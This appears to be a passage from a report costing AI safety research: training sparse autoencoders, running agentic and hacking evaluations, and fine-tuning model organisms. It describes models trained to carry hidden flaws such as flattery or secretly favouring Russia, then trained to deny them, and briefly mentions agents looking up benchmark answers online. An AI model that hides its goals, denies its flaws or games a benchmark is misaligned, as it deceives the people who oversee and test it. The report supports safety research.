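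The scores may be worth less than they cost. Chen examined stored scoring runs for 500 GPT-2 features and found that most of the passages in which a feature was active had been cut so that its activation peaked on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and checked only whether the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the description averaged 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked. Researchers should run a cheap check like this before spending heavily on scores.

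Labelling features by machine still saves a lot of staff time. A researcher who spent one minute on each of 16,384 features would need 273 hours, which would cost about $45,000 at $165 an hour.

### Features that span several layers

A model may spread one concept over several layers, in which case separate SAEs find it several times or only in part. Multi-layer versions address this by letting a feature read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones, but the compute needed to train them grows much faster with the number of layers. With the same number of features at each of 26 layers, separate transcoders need 26 encoders and 26 decoders. A cross-layer transcoder also needs 26 encoders, but it needs 351 decoders, one for each pairing of a layer that a feature reads from with a layer it writes to. By the ordinary formula, it takes about seven times as much compute to train,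 and for a 62-layer model it would take 16 times as much.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) limited the compute needed to train multi-layer models by using sparse kernels, low-level programs that skip multiplications by zero. If 100 of 16,384 features are active on a token, the kernels skip more than 99% of the decoder's work. The remaining compute is mostly in the encoders, whose number grows in proportion to the number of layers, so total compute grows roughly in proportion too. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team had to split the decoders across many chips. They shortened training further by starting multi-layer models from trained single-layer ones.

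Gemma Scope 2 includes full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, but it includes four-layer crosscoders for every size up to 27 billion. A four-layer crosscoder takes only 1.75 times as much compute as separate SAEs for the same layers, according to the ordinary formula.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the second suite involved training over 1 trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data. If each parameter was trained on 8 billion tokens, as in most of the first suite, the training took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP and would cost $83,000, or 3.3 researcher-months. This estimate is rough because the team adapted some SAEs from finished ones and sparse kernels skip part of the arithmetic. At cloud list rates, each month of storage would cost $2.2 million, or 88 researcher-months.

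### A million features on one GPU

Memory limits the width of an SAE before compute does. An SAE with 1,048,576 features on Gemma 2 2B has 4.8 billion parameters. Ordinary 32-bit training uses 16 bytes per parameter: four for its value, four for its gradient, and eight for two running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of the next update. That comes to 77 gigabytes, which nearly fills an 80-gigabyte H100 before the language model and the data are loaded.

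chanind-goodfire, in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a 2026 report from the interpretability company Goodfire, fitted such an SAE onto one H100. The method stores the parameters in 16 bits and the running averages in 8, and recalculates some large intermediate results instead of keeping them. Peak memory was 56.5 gibibytes, with Gemma 2 2B on the same chip.

Each step processed 4,096 tokens in 0.78 seconds. At that speed, 4 billion tokens would take 212 hours and cost $531 (0.02 researcher-months), about 2.5 times the formulas' estimate. The test showed that the SAE fits on the chip. It did not show that a full run would produce a good SAE, because it ran for only 200 steps and Goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 features.

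Lower precision also speeds up training. At 262,144 features, where 32-bit training still fits in memory, training with 16-bit parameters and 8-bit averages used 45% as much memory and ran 1.4 times as fast. Goodfire found no measurable loss of quality from 8-bit averages on a standard benchmark. But on the first token of each text, where activations are unusually large, the SAE's error was 23 times that of an SAE trained in 32-bit. Rounding the averages up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the expected value unchanged, cut this to about twice the 32-bit error and added 1.6% to the training time.

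The saving on chip rental is small in dollars. Fitting the job on one chip probably saves more in staff time, because a researcher no longer has to write and debug code that splits an SAE across several machines. Two days of that work costs more than twice as much as the 212-hour run.

### Using a suite that someone else has trained

Anyone can download the SAEs in *Gemma Scope*, *Gemma Scope 2* and *Llama Scope*. Training a single SAE with 131,072 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B would cost $206 by the formulas, and perhaps $500 at the speeds researchers have measured. Running a downloaded SAE over 10 million tokens costs about 32 cents. The $110,000 cost of *Gemma Scope* would be $1,100 per project if spread over 100 projects.

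Users of a shared SAE suite save more in labour than in compute. If a researcher needs two weeks to build and debug a training pipeline, the labour costs $12,500, at least 25 times as much as the compute for the SAE. A shared suite also lets different groups study the same features. Chanin used a Gemma Scope SAE to measure how much benchmark scores vary between repeated tests, so that part of the work had no training costs.

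The wider dictionaries in a suite are more expensive to analyse. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with about 262,000 features for most work on a model's behaviour. It suggests transcoders with about 16,000 features, particularly on the larger models, for tracing how features affect one another across layers.

These suites cover only certain open models, so a team that studies a new model has to train its own SAEs. Suites for new models may take longer to appear, because DeepMind's interpretability team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. For a modified version of a covered model, researchers can start from the existing SAEs. McDougall and colleagues trained the base models' SAEs further on chat data for use with the chat versions of Gemma 3.

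## Running agentic evaluation suites

One pass of one model through a suite of agent tasks costs from under a dollar to about $10,000. The best-documented example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents run from Princeton University. Running nine models on nine suites for HAL cost about $40,000, or 1.6 researcher-months at the reference rate.

The cost of an evaluation is:

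- Cost = models × tasks × repeats × (tokens at their prices + machine time) + grading + human baselines

Machine time is the cost of renting the computers the agent uses, including any GPUs. Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the answer, and much more when a model or a person must read the work. A human baseline measures how well people do the same tasks. Evaluators pay for it once and can reuse it for later models. Baselines and human grading count as staff costs in the compute-to-staff ratio.

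### One run of 12 million tokens

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) tested whether agents could convert published recordings of mouse brain activity into a common format. A typical attempt with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, took 180 steps, 56 minutes and 12 million tokens.

Almost all of those tokens were probably input. Agents doing similar work in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) averaged 11 to 17 million input tokens and only 70,000 to 89,000 output tokens. Most of the input was probably cached. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tested a model on robot tasks and found that 91.5% to 97% of input tokens came from the cache.

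The table prices a 12-million-token run at Fable 5.2's rates, assuming 80,000 output tokens and a cached share of 95%.

| Tokens | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| 11.32 million repeated input | $2.26 | $90.59 |
| 0.60 million new input | $4.77 | $4.77 |
| 0.08 million output | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| Total | $10.23 | $98.56 |

If only 90% of the input came from the cache, the run would cost $14.88, or 45% more, because a fresh token costs 40 times as much as a cached one. In general, if h is the cached share of the input and d is the cached price divided by the fresh price, caching divides the input bill by:

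- 1 ÷ (1 − h + h × d)

At Fable 5.2's prices, caching 95% of input tokens cuts input costs by a factor of 13.6. Smaller discounts on cached tokens save less. *PADMÉ* (2026) reports that caching cut total bills by a factor of two to four, with 90.5% of input cached. If we ignore output costs, this corresponds to cached tokens priced at 17% to 45% of fresh ones.

Writing to the cache can also be expensive. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes one very long session with Claude Sonnet 4.6 that cost about $140. Reading 180 million tokens from the cache cost $54, and writing 20 million tokens to it cost $75, more than half of the bill.

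Machine time and grading add only about $3 to the cost of the 12-million-token run, bringing the total to $13.26. Zhang and Branson gave each agent a GPU, which would cost $1.40 for 56 minutes at $1.50 an hour. Two AI judges used another 1.9 million tokens per run, which would cost $1.63 at the run's average token price. Testing one model on all eight datasets, three times each, would cost $318, less than the cost of two hours of a researcher's time.

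### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Spread evenly over the nine models and nine benchmarks, that is $494 per model-benchmark pair.

Costs varied widely around the average. A run of ScienceAgentBench cost $13 on average, and a run of Online Mind2Web cost more than $450. Hugging Face compiled the leaderboard's figures in April 2026 and found that costs varied even more within a single benchmark.

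| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Cheapest run | Most expensive run | Highest cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analysing scientific data | 102 | $0.19 | $77 | $0.75 |
| SciCode | Programming scientific methods | 338 | $0.12 | $625 | $1.85 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | $5 | $1,610 | $5.37 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing papers' results | 45 | $2 | $510 | $11.33 |
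| GAIA | Answering questions with web research | 165 | $7.80 | $2,829 | $17.15 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software bugs | 50 | $4 | $1,600 | $32.00 |

On SciCode, the most expensive run cost about 5,200 times as much as the cheapest. Token prices differed at most 190-fold between models, so the number of tokens must have differed at least 27-fold. Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

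Spending more often bought nothing. Princeton University's *HAL*, the live leaderboard, includes these pairs:

| Benchmark | Cheaper run | More expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode | o4-mini: $1.74, 9.2% correct | Claude Opus 4.1: $625, 7.7% |
| TAU-bench Airline | o4-mini: $11, 56.0% | Claude Opus 4.1: $180, 54.0% |
| Online Mind2Web | GPT-5: $171, 42.3% | Claude Sonnet 4: $1,577, 40.0% |
| GAIA | Claude Sonnet 4.5: $178, 74.5% | Claude Opus 4.1: $562, 68.5% |

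The differences in score are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in cost range from threefold to 359-fold. Some of the pairs also used different scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

HAL's models date from 2025, and its team has paused testing new ones. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the June 2026 cost of running three newer frontier models on five benchmarks, four of them in software engineering. A single pass cost between $64 and $2,270. The 15 passes cost $11,541 in total, or $2.22 per rollout, which is close to HAL's $1.84, although the mix of tasks was different.

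### Scaffolds and spending limits

The scaffold determines how much text the model sees at each step, how many steps it takes and how often it retries. Hugging Face cites a $22,000 comparison by a project called Exgentic, in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations, and names the scaffold as a main cause.

A cheaper scaffold can also perform better. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, GPT-6 Astra cost $7.82 per attempt and succeeded 46% of the time when it controlled the robot directly. With a scaffold that let it call a separate robot-control model, it cost $2.63 per attempt and succeeded 53% of the time. HAL's general-purpose scaffold, by contrast, cost less than specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons but usually scored lower. This is a problem for safety testing, because a model that looks harmless in a cheap scaffold may prove much more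 capable in one that an attacker has tuned.

Spending limits have a similar effect. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) stopped each attempt at a hacking challenge once it had cost $2.10. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of the challenges under that limit, and 76.1% for $0.80 or less each. On questions about investigating an attack, doubling the limit to $4.20 raised the same model's score by only 0.9 percentage points. A limit that is generous for one kind of task may therefore hide much of a model's ability on another.

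The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assumed a budget of 2.5 million tokens in its February 2026 estimate of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the average price in the 12-million-token example, that many tokens would cost about $2. METR limits time instead of tokens in RE-Bench, its test of AI research skills, giving agents eight hours for each task.

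### Tasks in which the agent trains models

In some suites, the agent does machine-learning research, so running them means paying for GPUs as well as tokens. Safety researchers use these suites to judge how much AI could speed up its own development. The table uses Hugging Face's figures, which price an A10, an older and smaller Nvidia GPU, at $1.50 an hour.

| Suite | One evaluation | Cost | Six models, three repeats |
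|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 research problems, 8 hours each on 1 to 6 H100s | $140–$840 | $2,500–$15,100 |
| ResearchGym | 5 research problems, 3 attempts at each | $540–$1,260 | $3,200–$7,600 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | Writing the code for 20 papers without running it | $4,200 | $75,600 |
| MLE-bench | 75 data-science competitions, 24 hours each on an A10 | $5,500 | $99,000 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 papers | $9,500 | $171,000 |

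The RE-Bench figures cover only the chips. A single ResearchGym evaluation already includes three repeats, so the last column multiplies its single-evaluation figure by six and the others by 18.

Most of the cost of running PaperBench is tokens. OpenAI's o1 model used about $400 worth on each of the 20 papers, or $8,000 in total, while 12 hours of A10 time per paper added only $360 across all 20. Grading costs another $1,320, because a model checks each replication against a detailed list of criteria (8,316 in all). With o1 as the judge instead of the cheaper o3-mini, grading would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as running the agent.

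MLE-bench has a firmer minimum cost because its 1,800 GPU-hours cost $2,700 regardless of the model tested or the price of tokens. The tokens that o1-preview used would cost $1,620 at Fable 5.2's uncached prices, so GPUs would make up more than 60% of the bill.

At the reference rate, comparing six models on PaperBench with three repeats costs 6.8 researcher-months. Few small-team safety projects could afford that, which explains why OpenAI released the Code-Dev version. Code-Dev costs less than half as much, but it cannot show whether the agent's code reproduces the paper's results.

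### Repeats

Most published scores come from one attempt per task. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The two best scores on HAL's SWE-bench Verified Mini, 72% and 68%, are therefore too close to rank. Repeating the same 50 tasks averages out variation between attempts, but only adding more tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks.

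Repeated runs also measure reliability. Hugging Face cites an agent that succeeded in 60% of single attempts on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the second figure would be under 2%. The agent must have been reliable on some tasks and failed often or always on others, a difference that can't be seen from one attempt per task.

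Eight repeats would raise the cost of HAL from $40,000 to $320,000, or from 1.6 researcher-months to 12.8. Evaluating one model on PaperBench would cost $76,000.

Looking for rare misbehaviour takes many more rollouts. An evaluator needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 rollouts. That costs $5,500 at HAL's average cost per rollout and $39,700 at the neuroscience run's $13.26 per rollout.

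### Hacking tests

Tests of hacking skill are among the most common safety evaluations, and the standard ones are cheap to run. Kassianik and colleagues ran eight models three times each through Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges. Six of the models cost between $37 and $95 each to test. Testing all eight cost $331, about as much as two hours of a researcher's time.

The other two models cost less than $2 each because they refused most or all of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117. When a model refuses this often, a score near zero reflects its safeguards and doesn't measure its skill. To measure skill, evaluators need access to versions with the safeguards off, and companies give few outsiders that access.

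*ReproBench* (2026) had agents reproduce software vulnerabilities from scratch. Its 369 recorded runs cost $329, or $0.89 each, even though they averaged 3.2 million tokens. Most of those tokens were cached, and several of the models were cheap.

Longer and more realistic tests cost far more per attempt. Zero Energy is AISI's simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (December 2026) reports that, with their safeguards disabled, both models broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, about 90 times the cost of an average HAL rollout.

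Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI ran the model 12 times. At the median cost, 12 runs come to $2,016, which would pay for 0.08 researcher-months. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median, so a budget based on a single trial run could be badly wrong.

### Building tasks, paying people and reading transcripts

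*Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build. At the reference rate, five months of one person's time costs $125,000, or 62 times the cost of the 12 runs. If one person built it, the compute-to-staff ratio would be 0.016, and a larger team would lower it further.

AISI can reuse the range for other companies' models, but perhaps not for long. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute had expected it to remain unbeaten for some time. Once models succeed every time, a test no longer distinguishes strong models from stronger ones, and someone has to build a harder test. An earlier AISI range lasted little longer. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding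 in 3 of 10 attempts.

Even a finished benchmark needs staff time before a team can use it. Kapoor and colleagues say setting one up could take a person-week, which costs about $5,800. At that rate, setting up nine benchmarks would cost $52,000, more than all of HAL's computing. The team wrote shared software that reduced the work to hours, but writing it was itself a large engineering project. If HAL's 31 authors spent an average of one month each, staff time cost $775,000 and the ratio of compute cost to staff cost was 0.05. Running every evaluation eight times would have raised the ratio to 0.41.

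Collecting a human baseline can cost more than evaluating many models. RE-Bench's baseline consists of 71 eight-hour attempts by experts. At $165 an hour, their time was worth $94,000, at least 110 times the chip cost of running one model through the suite. Evaluators can save this money by estimating how long people would need, though an estimate is less certain than a measurement. AISI estimated 20 hours for its earlier range.

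Grading by hand is also expensive. Zhang and Branson each rated 1,236 decisions that agents had made in 48 runs. If each rating took two minutes, they spent 82 hours in total, worth $13,600. AI judges could grade the same runs for about $80, but they were much less accurate. Even with an expert's solution to compare against, about two-thirds of the mistakes they flagged were false alarms. Without that solution, the Claude judge caught only 28% of the real mistakes and the Codex judge 56%, so an expert still had to solve every task first.

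Reading transcripts takes even longer. At ten minutes each, reading a transcript costs $27.50 of a researcher's time, compared with $1.84 to produce the rollout. Reading all of HAL's transcripts at that pace would cost $598,000, or 24 researcher-months. Kapoor and colleagues instead had language models search 1,634 of them for signs of trouble, then checked a sample by hand.

One group of evaluators found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online. They also had to discard one scaffold's results, after paying for the runs, because it contained examples from the test itself. Evaluators who skip this kind of check save staff time but risk publishing misleading scores.

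### Subsets, early stopping and shared logs

Evaluators can cut costs by running fewer tasks. For tests made up of single questions, a well-chosen subset can be 100 to 200 times cheaper and still rank models in nearly the same order. The savings are smaller for agents. Hugging Face reports that keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. With the largest of those reductions, HAL would have cost $11,400.

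The method preserves rankings but changes the scores, and it needs results from earlier agents. It also discards the hardest tasks, which often matter most in a test for dangerous abilities because the aim is to notice when a model first does something no earlier model could.

Early stopping shortens attempts. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on past runs, one to predict success and the other failure. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the system halts the agent and records the predicted result. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, this stopped about 35% of runs early and cut steps by 26%. Input tokens fell by more, 33%, because the skipped steps come late in a run, when the agent resends the longest transcripts.

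The predictions were right 95% of the time. Agents' scores changed by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and their rankings barely changed. On two other benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 89% to 97% and the method removed 13% to 25% of steps. Cutting 30% from the cost of a $715 pass saves about $215, so a team that runs the benchmark dozens of times would soon recover the cost of setting up the system.

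Early stopping has a serious drawback for safety work because a halted run has no record of the steps the agent would have taken next. The classifiers predict whether the agent will finish its task, but a safety researcher may care about other behavior, such as whether the agent deletes a log afterward. The classifiers also learn from older agents, so they may misjudge a new model that behaves differently, and a new range such as Zero Energy has no past runs to learn from.

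Sharing logs avoids the cost of repeating work. HAL publishes its transcripts, encrypted to keep them out of future models' training data, so other researchers can study how agents behave without paying for new rollouts. This could save a lot, since one independent reproduction of HAL cost $46,000, more than the original. Hugging Face promotes Every Eval Ever, a common format for such records.

Logs cover only the models, scaffolds and limits that someone has already tested, so they are least useful for a newly released model, when a safety evaluation is most urgent. None of these methods is worth much effort for small suites. Cutting 70% from a $40 Cybench run saves $28, which is the cost of ten minutes of a researcher's time.

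## Fine-tuning model organisms

Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples takes less than half an hour on one H100 and costs about $1. Writing the examples and checking the result cost much more. With repeats and controls, a small model organism costs about $400, about the same as two and a half hours of a researcher's time.

Researchers first write or generate examples of the flaw, such as conversations in which an assistant gives reckless medical advice. They fine-tune a model on these examples, then test whether it shows the flaw and has kept its ordinary abilities. They repeat the work with other random seeds and models, and with a control. The control, usually a model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, shows whether the flaw comes from the content of the examples or from fine-tuning in general.

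### A small organism, stage by stage

- Writing the data: dollars ≈ examples × (instruction tokens × input price + example tokens × output price)
- Total ≈ data + models × conditions × seeds × (fine-tuning + checks)

A set of 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each contains 3 million tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the standard training rule, or 24 minutes on an H100 at 40% utilisation. Having Fable 5.2 write the examples costs $120, plus $24 if each one needs a 500-token instruction.

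The usual test for a flaw comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered this by training models to write insecure code, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In the test, researchers ask the model eight harmless questions 100 times each, and a judge model scores every answer for alignment and coherence. If the judge reads 700 tokens per score, testing one model costs $9.30 with Fable 5.2.

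A test of general ability costs about $2.50. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that each benchmark took less than one GPU-hour per model. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a project on code completion, each test took about eight minutes on eight H100s, which comes to $2.67.

The table covers three seeds of an organism and three of its control, and tests the original model as well.

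| Stage | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing flawed examples | 6,000 | $144 |
| Writing harmless answers for the control | 6,000 | $144 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 runs | $6 |
| Judging answers for the flaw | 7 models, 800 answers each | $65 |
| Testing general ability | 7 models, 3 benchmarks each | $53 |
| Total | | $412 |

Fine-tuning accounts for 1.5% of the total. Batch discounts on writing and judging would lower the bill to $236, and reusing a published dataset would save the $288 spent on writing one. Having a researcher check the judge on 200 answers, at one minute each, would add $550 in staff time.

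### What LoRA saves

Most researchers build organisms with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A:

- New weights = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The rank r sets the adapter's size, and α sets its strength. If W is a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, it contains 26.2 million numbers. At rank 32, B and A together contain 327,680, or 1.25% as many.

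LoRA reduces the arithmetic by only about a third, which lowers the cost of the 32-billion-parameter run from $1.00 to 67 cents. It reduces memory use much more. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 gigabytes for this model, which requires at least seven H100s. With LoRA, the frozen 16-bit weights need two bytes each, so the 64-gigabyte model fits on one.

Real runs are slower than the formula suggests. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports runs of 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or H200 for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which cost $0.83 to $3.13. The training sets had about 4,100 examples. If each example has 500 tokens, the formula gives five minutes for one pass with a 14-billion-parameter model. A run still costs less than two minutes of a researcher's pay.

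### Rented chips and hosted fine-tuning

Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, fine-tunes open models with LoRA and charges by the token. The Decoder reports that several customers' jobs can share hardware because each trains only a small adapter. The table gives the cost of training on 3 million tokens. Tinker's January prices come from SkillsMP's copy, its July price from Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026), and Together AI's May price from CostBench's *Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026*.

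| Model and service | Per million training tokens | 3 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on Tinker, January 2026 | $0.22 | $0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B on Tinker, January 2026 | $0.36 | $1.08 |
| Qwen3-8B on Tinker, from 17 July 2026 | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| Models up to 16 billion parameters on Together AI, May 2026 | from $0.48 | from $1.44 |
| 8-billion-parameter model on a rented H100 at 40% utilisation | $0.06 | $0.17 |

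The 30-billion-parameter model costs less than the 8-billion one because it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

Huynh estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models. For Qwen3-8B, this means renting a GPU costs 11 to 22 cents per million tokens, which corresponds to 10–20% utilisation at $2.50 an hour. If setting up a rented machine takes a day of a researcher's time, or $1,320, the team needs to train on 4 to 6 billion tokens to recover that cost, which is at least 1,300 runs of the size in the table. Hosted training is therefore cheaper for most organism projects, though a team that wants to study the model's internal activity still needs a GPU.

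### The 56 organisms in AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 organisms in *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B so that researchers could compare methods of finding hidden flaws. They used 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained one model on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which showed the behaviour, and another on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe a model behaving that way.

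They then trained two versions of each model to deny the flaw, one using only examples of what to say and the other using KTO, a method that also uses examples of what not to say.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) gives token counts for four of the behaviours, which are enough to estimate the cost. The table assumes LoRA at 40% utilisation and 2025 list prices for output tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the documents, at $4 per million tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced everything else, at $15 per million.

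| Training set for one behaviour | Tokens | Writing it | One training run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 13.7 million | $55 | $6.66 | 1 |
| Chat transcripts | 5.8 million | $87 | $2.82 | 1 |
| Denial, good examples only | 5.4 million | $66 | $2.61 | 2 |
| Denial, KTO | 2.4 million | $23 | $1.76 | 2 |

For all 14 behaviours, writing the data costs about $3,200 and training costs $255. The actual gap is larger because the writing figure excludes the instructions, the discarded conversations and the models that filtered the conversations. If the 11 authors averaged one month each, staff time cost $275,000, and compute for the model organisms came to 1.3% of that. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the same behaviours into the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which would add about $51 and need no new data.

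### Failed flaws and damaged models

A finished organism may show its flaw too weakly to be useful. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench organisms using criteria set in advance. To pass, an organism had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so each usable organism cost nearly twice as much as a single training run.

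Training can also damage abilities and beliefs unrelated to the intended flaw. Nutter and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B organisms trained on synthetic documents gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1% before training. If such a model makes false statements, a researcher can't easily tell whether the cause is the intended flaw or a general failure to distinguish real things from fictional ones.

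*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed 11 earlier projects. All 11 measured the flaw they had trained into the model, but only four explicitly reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of ordinary chat.

The damage can change the results of later experiments. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 small organisms with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The originals had kept 86% of the base model's chat score, and retraining recovered much of the loss. The logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate predictions, improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most.

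Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which mainly found that interpretability results depend strongly on how an organism was trained. The logit lens worked better on organisms that scored higher on general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These correlations don't prove that damage causes the tool to fail, but they are a good reason to spend $2.50 on a knowledge test before building an interpretability study on an organism.

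A cheap remedy is to lower the adapter's strength after training, which moves the model back towards its original state. This needs no further training, but each new strength needs another round of checks, which costs about $17 by the earlier estimate.

### Seeds and controls

Large comparisons use most of their compute on judging. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 organisms, with matched controls for 12 of the datasets. Their test has 3,202 items with up to ten answers each, and two judges score every answer for behaviour and coherence.

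At 700 tokens per score, each judge reads 45 million tokens per organism. That costs $18 with GPT-4.1-mini, at the list price of $0.40 per million input tokens, and $11 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on rented chips. Generating the answers adds about $3, for a total of $32 per organism. Testing all 104 organisms and 96 controls would cost about $6,400. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on 4,000 examples costs about 20 cents.

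Domingues and colleagues trained only one seed of each organism because extra seeds would have needed much more compute. Two more seeds would add $12,800, which is about the cost of half a researcher-month and more than a university spends on a doctoral student in a month.

However, a result from one seed can be wrong. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as the control, and planned two seeds for each. Three models became significantly more misaligned than their controls with one seed but not the other.

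The 12 models in that study use about 270 billion parameters per token between them, so training each one on 5,400 examples of 500 tokens costs $5 in total, and training two seeds of both conditions costs $20. The study evaluated over a million answers. Judging a million answers would cost $400 if the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 400 tokens for each, at its list price of $1 per million input tokens.

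Schreiber and Goldstein also tested models at several points during training. In the most strongly affected run, the model had fully learned the coding task by step 8 of 40 but was not yet significantly misaligned. A team that stops training as soon as the model has learned the examples may therefore end up without the flaw it wanted.

Training costs become noticeable when an experiment combines many conditions. Askin and colleagues trained a model on each of 12 kinds of bad data, then tried to repair each resulting model with each of 12 kinds of good data. That takes 144 repair runs per base model, which would cost $120 to $450 based on the run times they report.

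### Organisms that cost more

Training on synthetic documents is cheap, as the AuditBench figures show. Adding them before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, is the most realistic approach but is expensive, because researchers must repeat post-training every time they change the documents.

Nutter and colleagues describe one such project, in which another team trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about a billion tokens using 88 GH200 chips. By the standard rule, this training required at most 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 500 H100-hours costing $1,250, excluding post-training. Reserving all 88 chips for a full day would cost $5,280.

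Their own alternative, grafting, trains an adapter on the raw model and adds it to the finished assistant. This takes one fine-tuning run, and the same adapter works on later versions of the assistant. On average, grafting more than halved the damage to the model's beliefs and preferences. Before the denial training, it also weakened the intended behaviour by 7 points out of 100 on Qwen3-14B and 32 points on Llama 3.3 70B.

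Reinforcement learning costs more than supervised fine-tuning because the model has to generate new answers throughout training. Training a 32-billion-parameter model for 200 updates, each using 512 answers of 1,000 tokens, requires generating 102 million tokens. Generating them takes 36 H100-hours at 5% utilisation and costs $91, and training on them costs another $34. The total of $125 is 125 times the cost of the supervised run, and answers ten times as long would raise the total to $1,250.

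Failed attempts add to the cost. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a reinforcement-learning project that did not build model organisms, used two H100s for training and sometimes a third for evaluation. Extra training launches were its largest cost beyond the reported runs. Three H100s cost $180 a day, so 20 launches lasting a day each would cost $3,600, or 0.14 researcher-months.

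For the largest open models, memory costs more than arithmetic. Schreiber and Goldstein's biggest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. One H100 could do the arithmetic for training it on their 5,400 examples in 17 minutes. But its weights fill 17 H100s at 16-bit precision, so a team would probably rent three eight-chip servers at $60 an hour. A hosted service avoids the need for each team to rent its own servers by sharing the loaded model between customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker, one such service, had added Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

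Fine-tuning a closed model costs more per token. OpenAI's list price for GPT-4o was $25 per million training tokens, so the 3-million-token example would cost $75. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't test other closed models because Anthropic and Google did not offer fine-tuning. Labs can build model organisms from their own models, as Anthropic did for the 2025 auditing study by Marks and colleagues, but outsiders can't estimate what this costs them.

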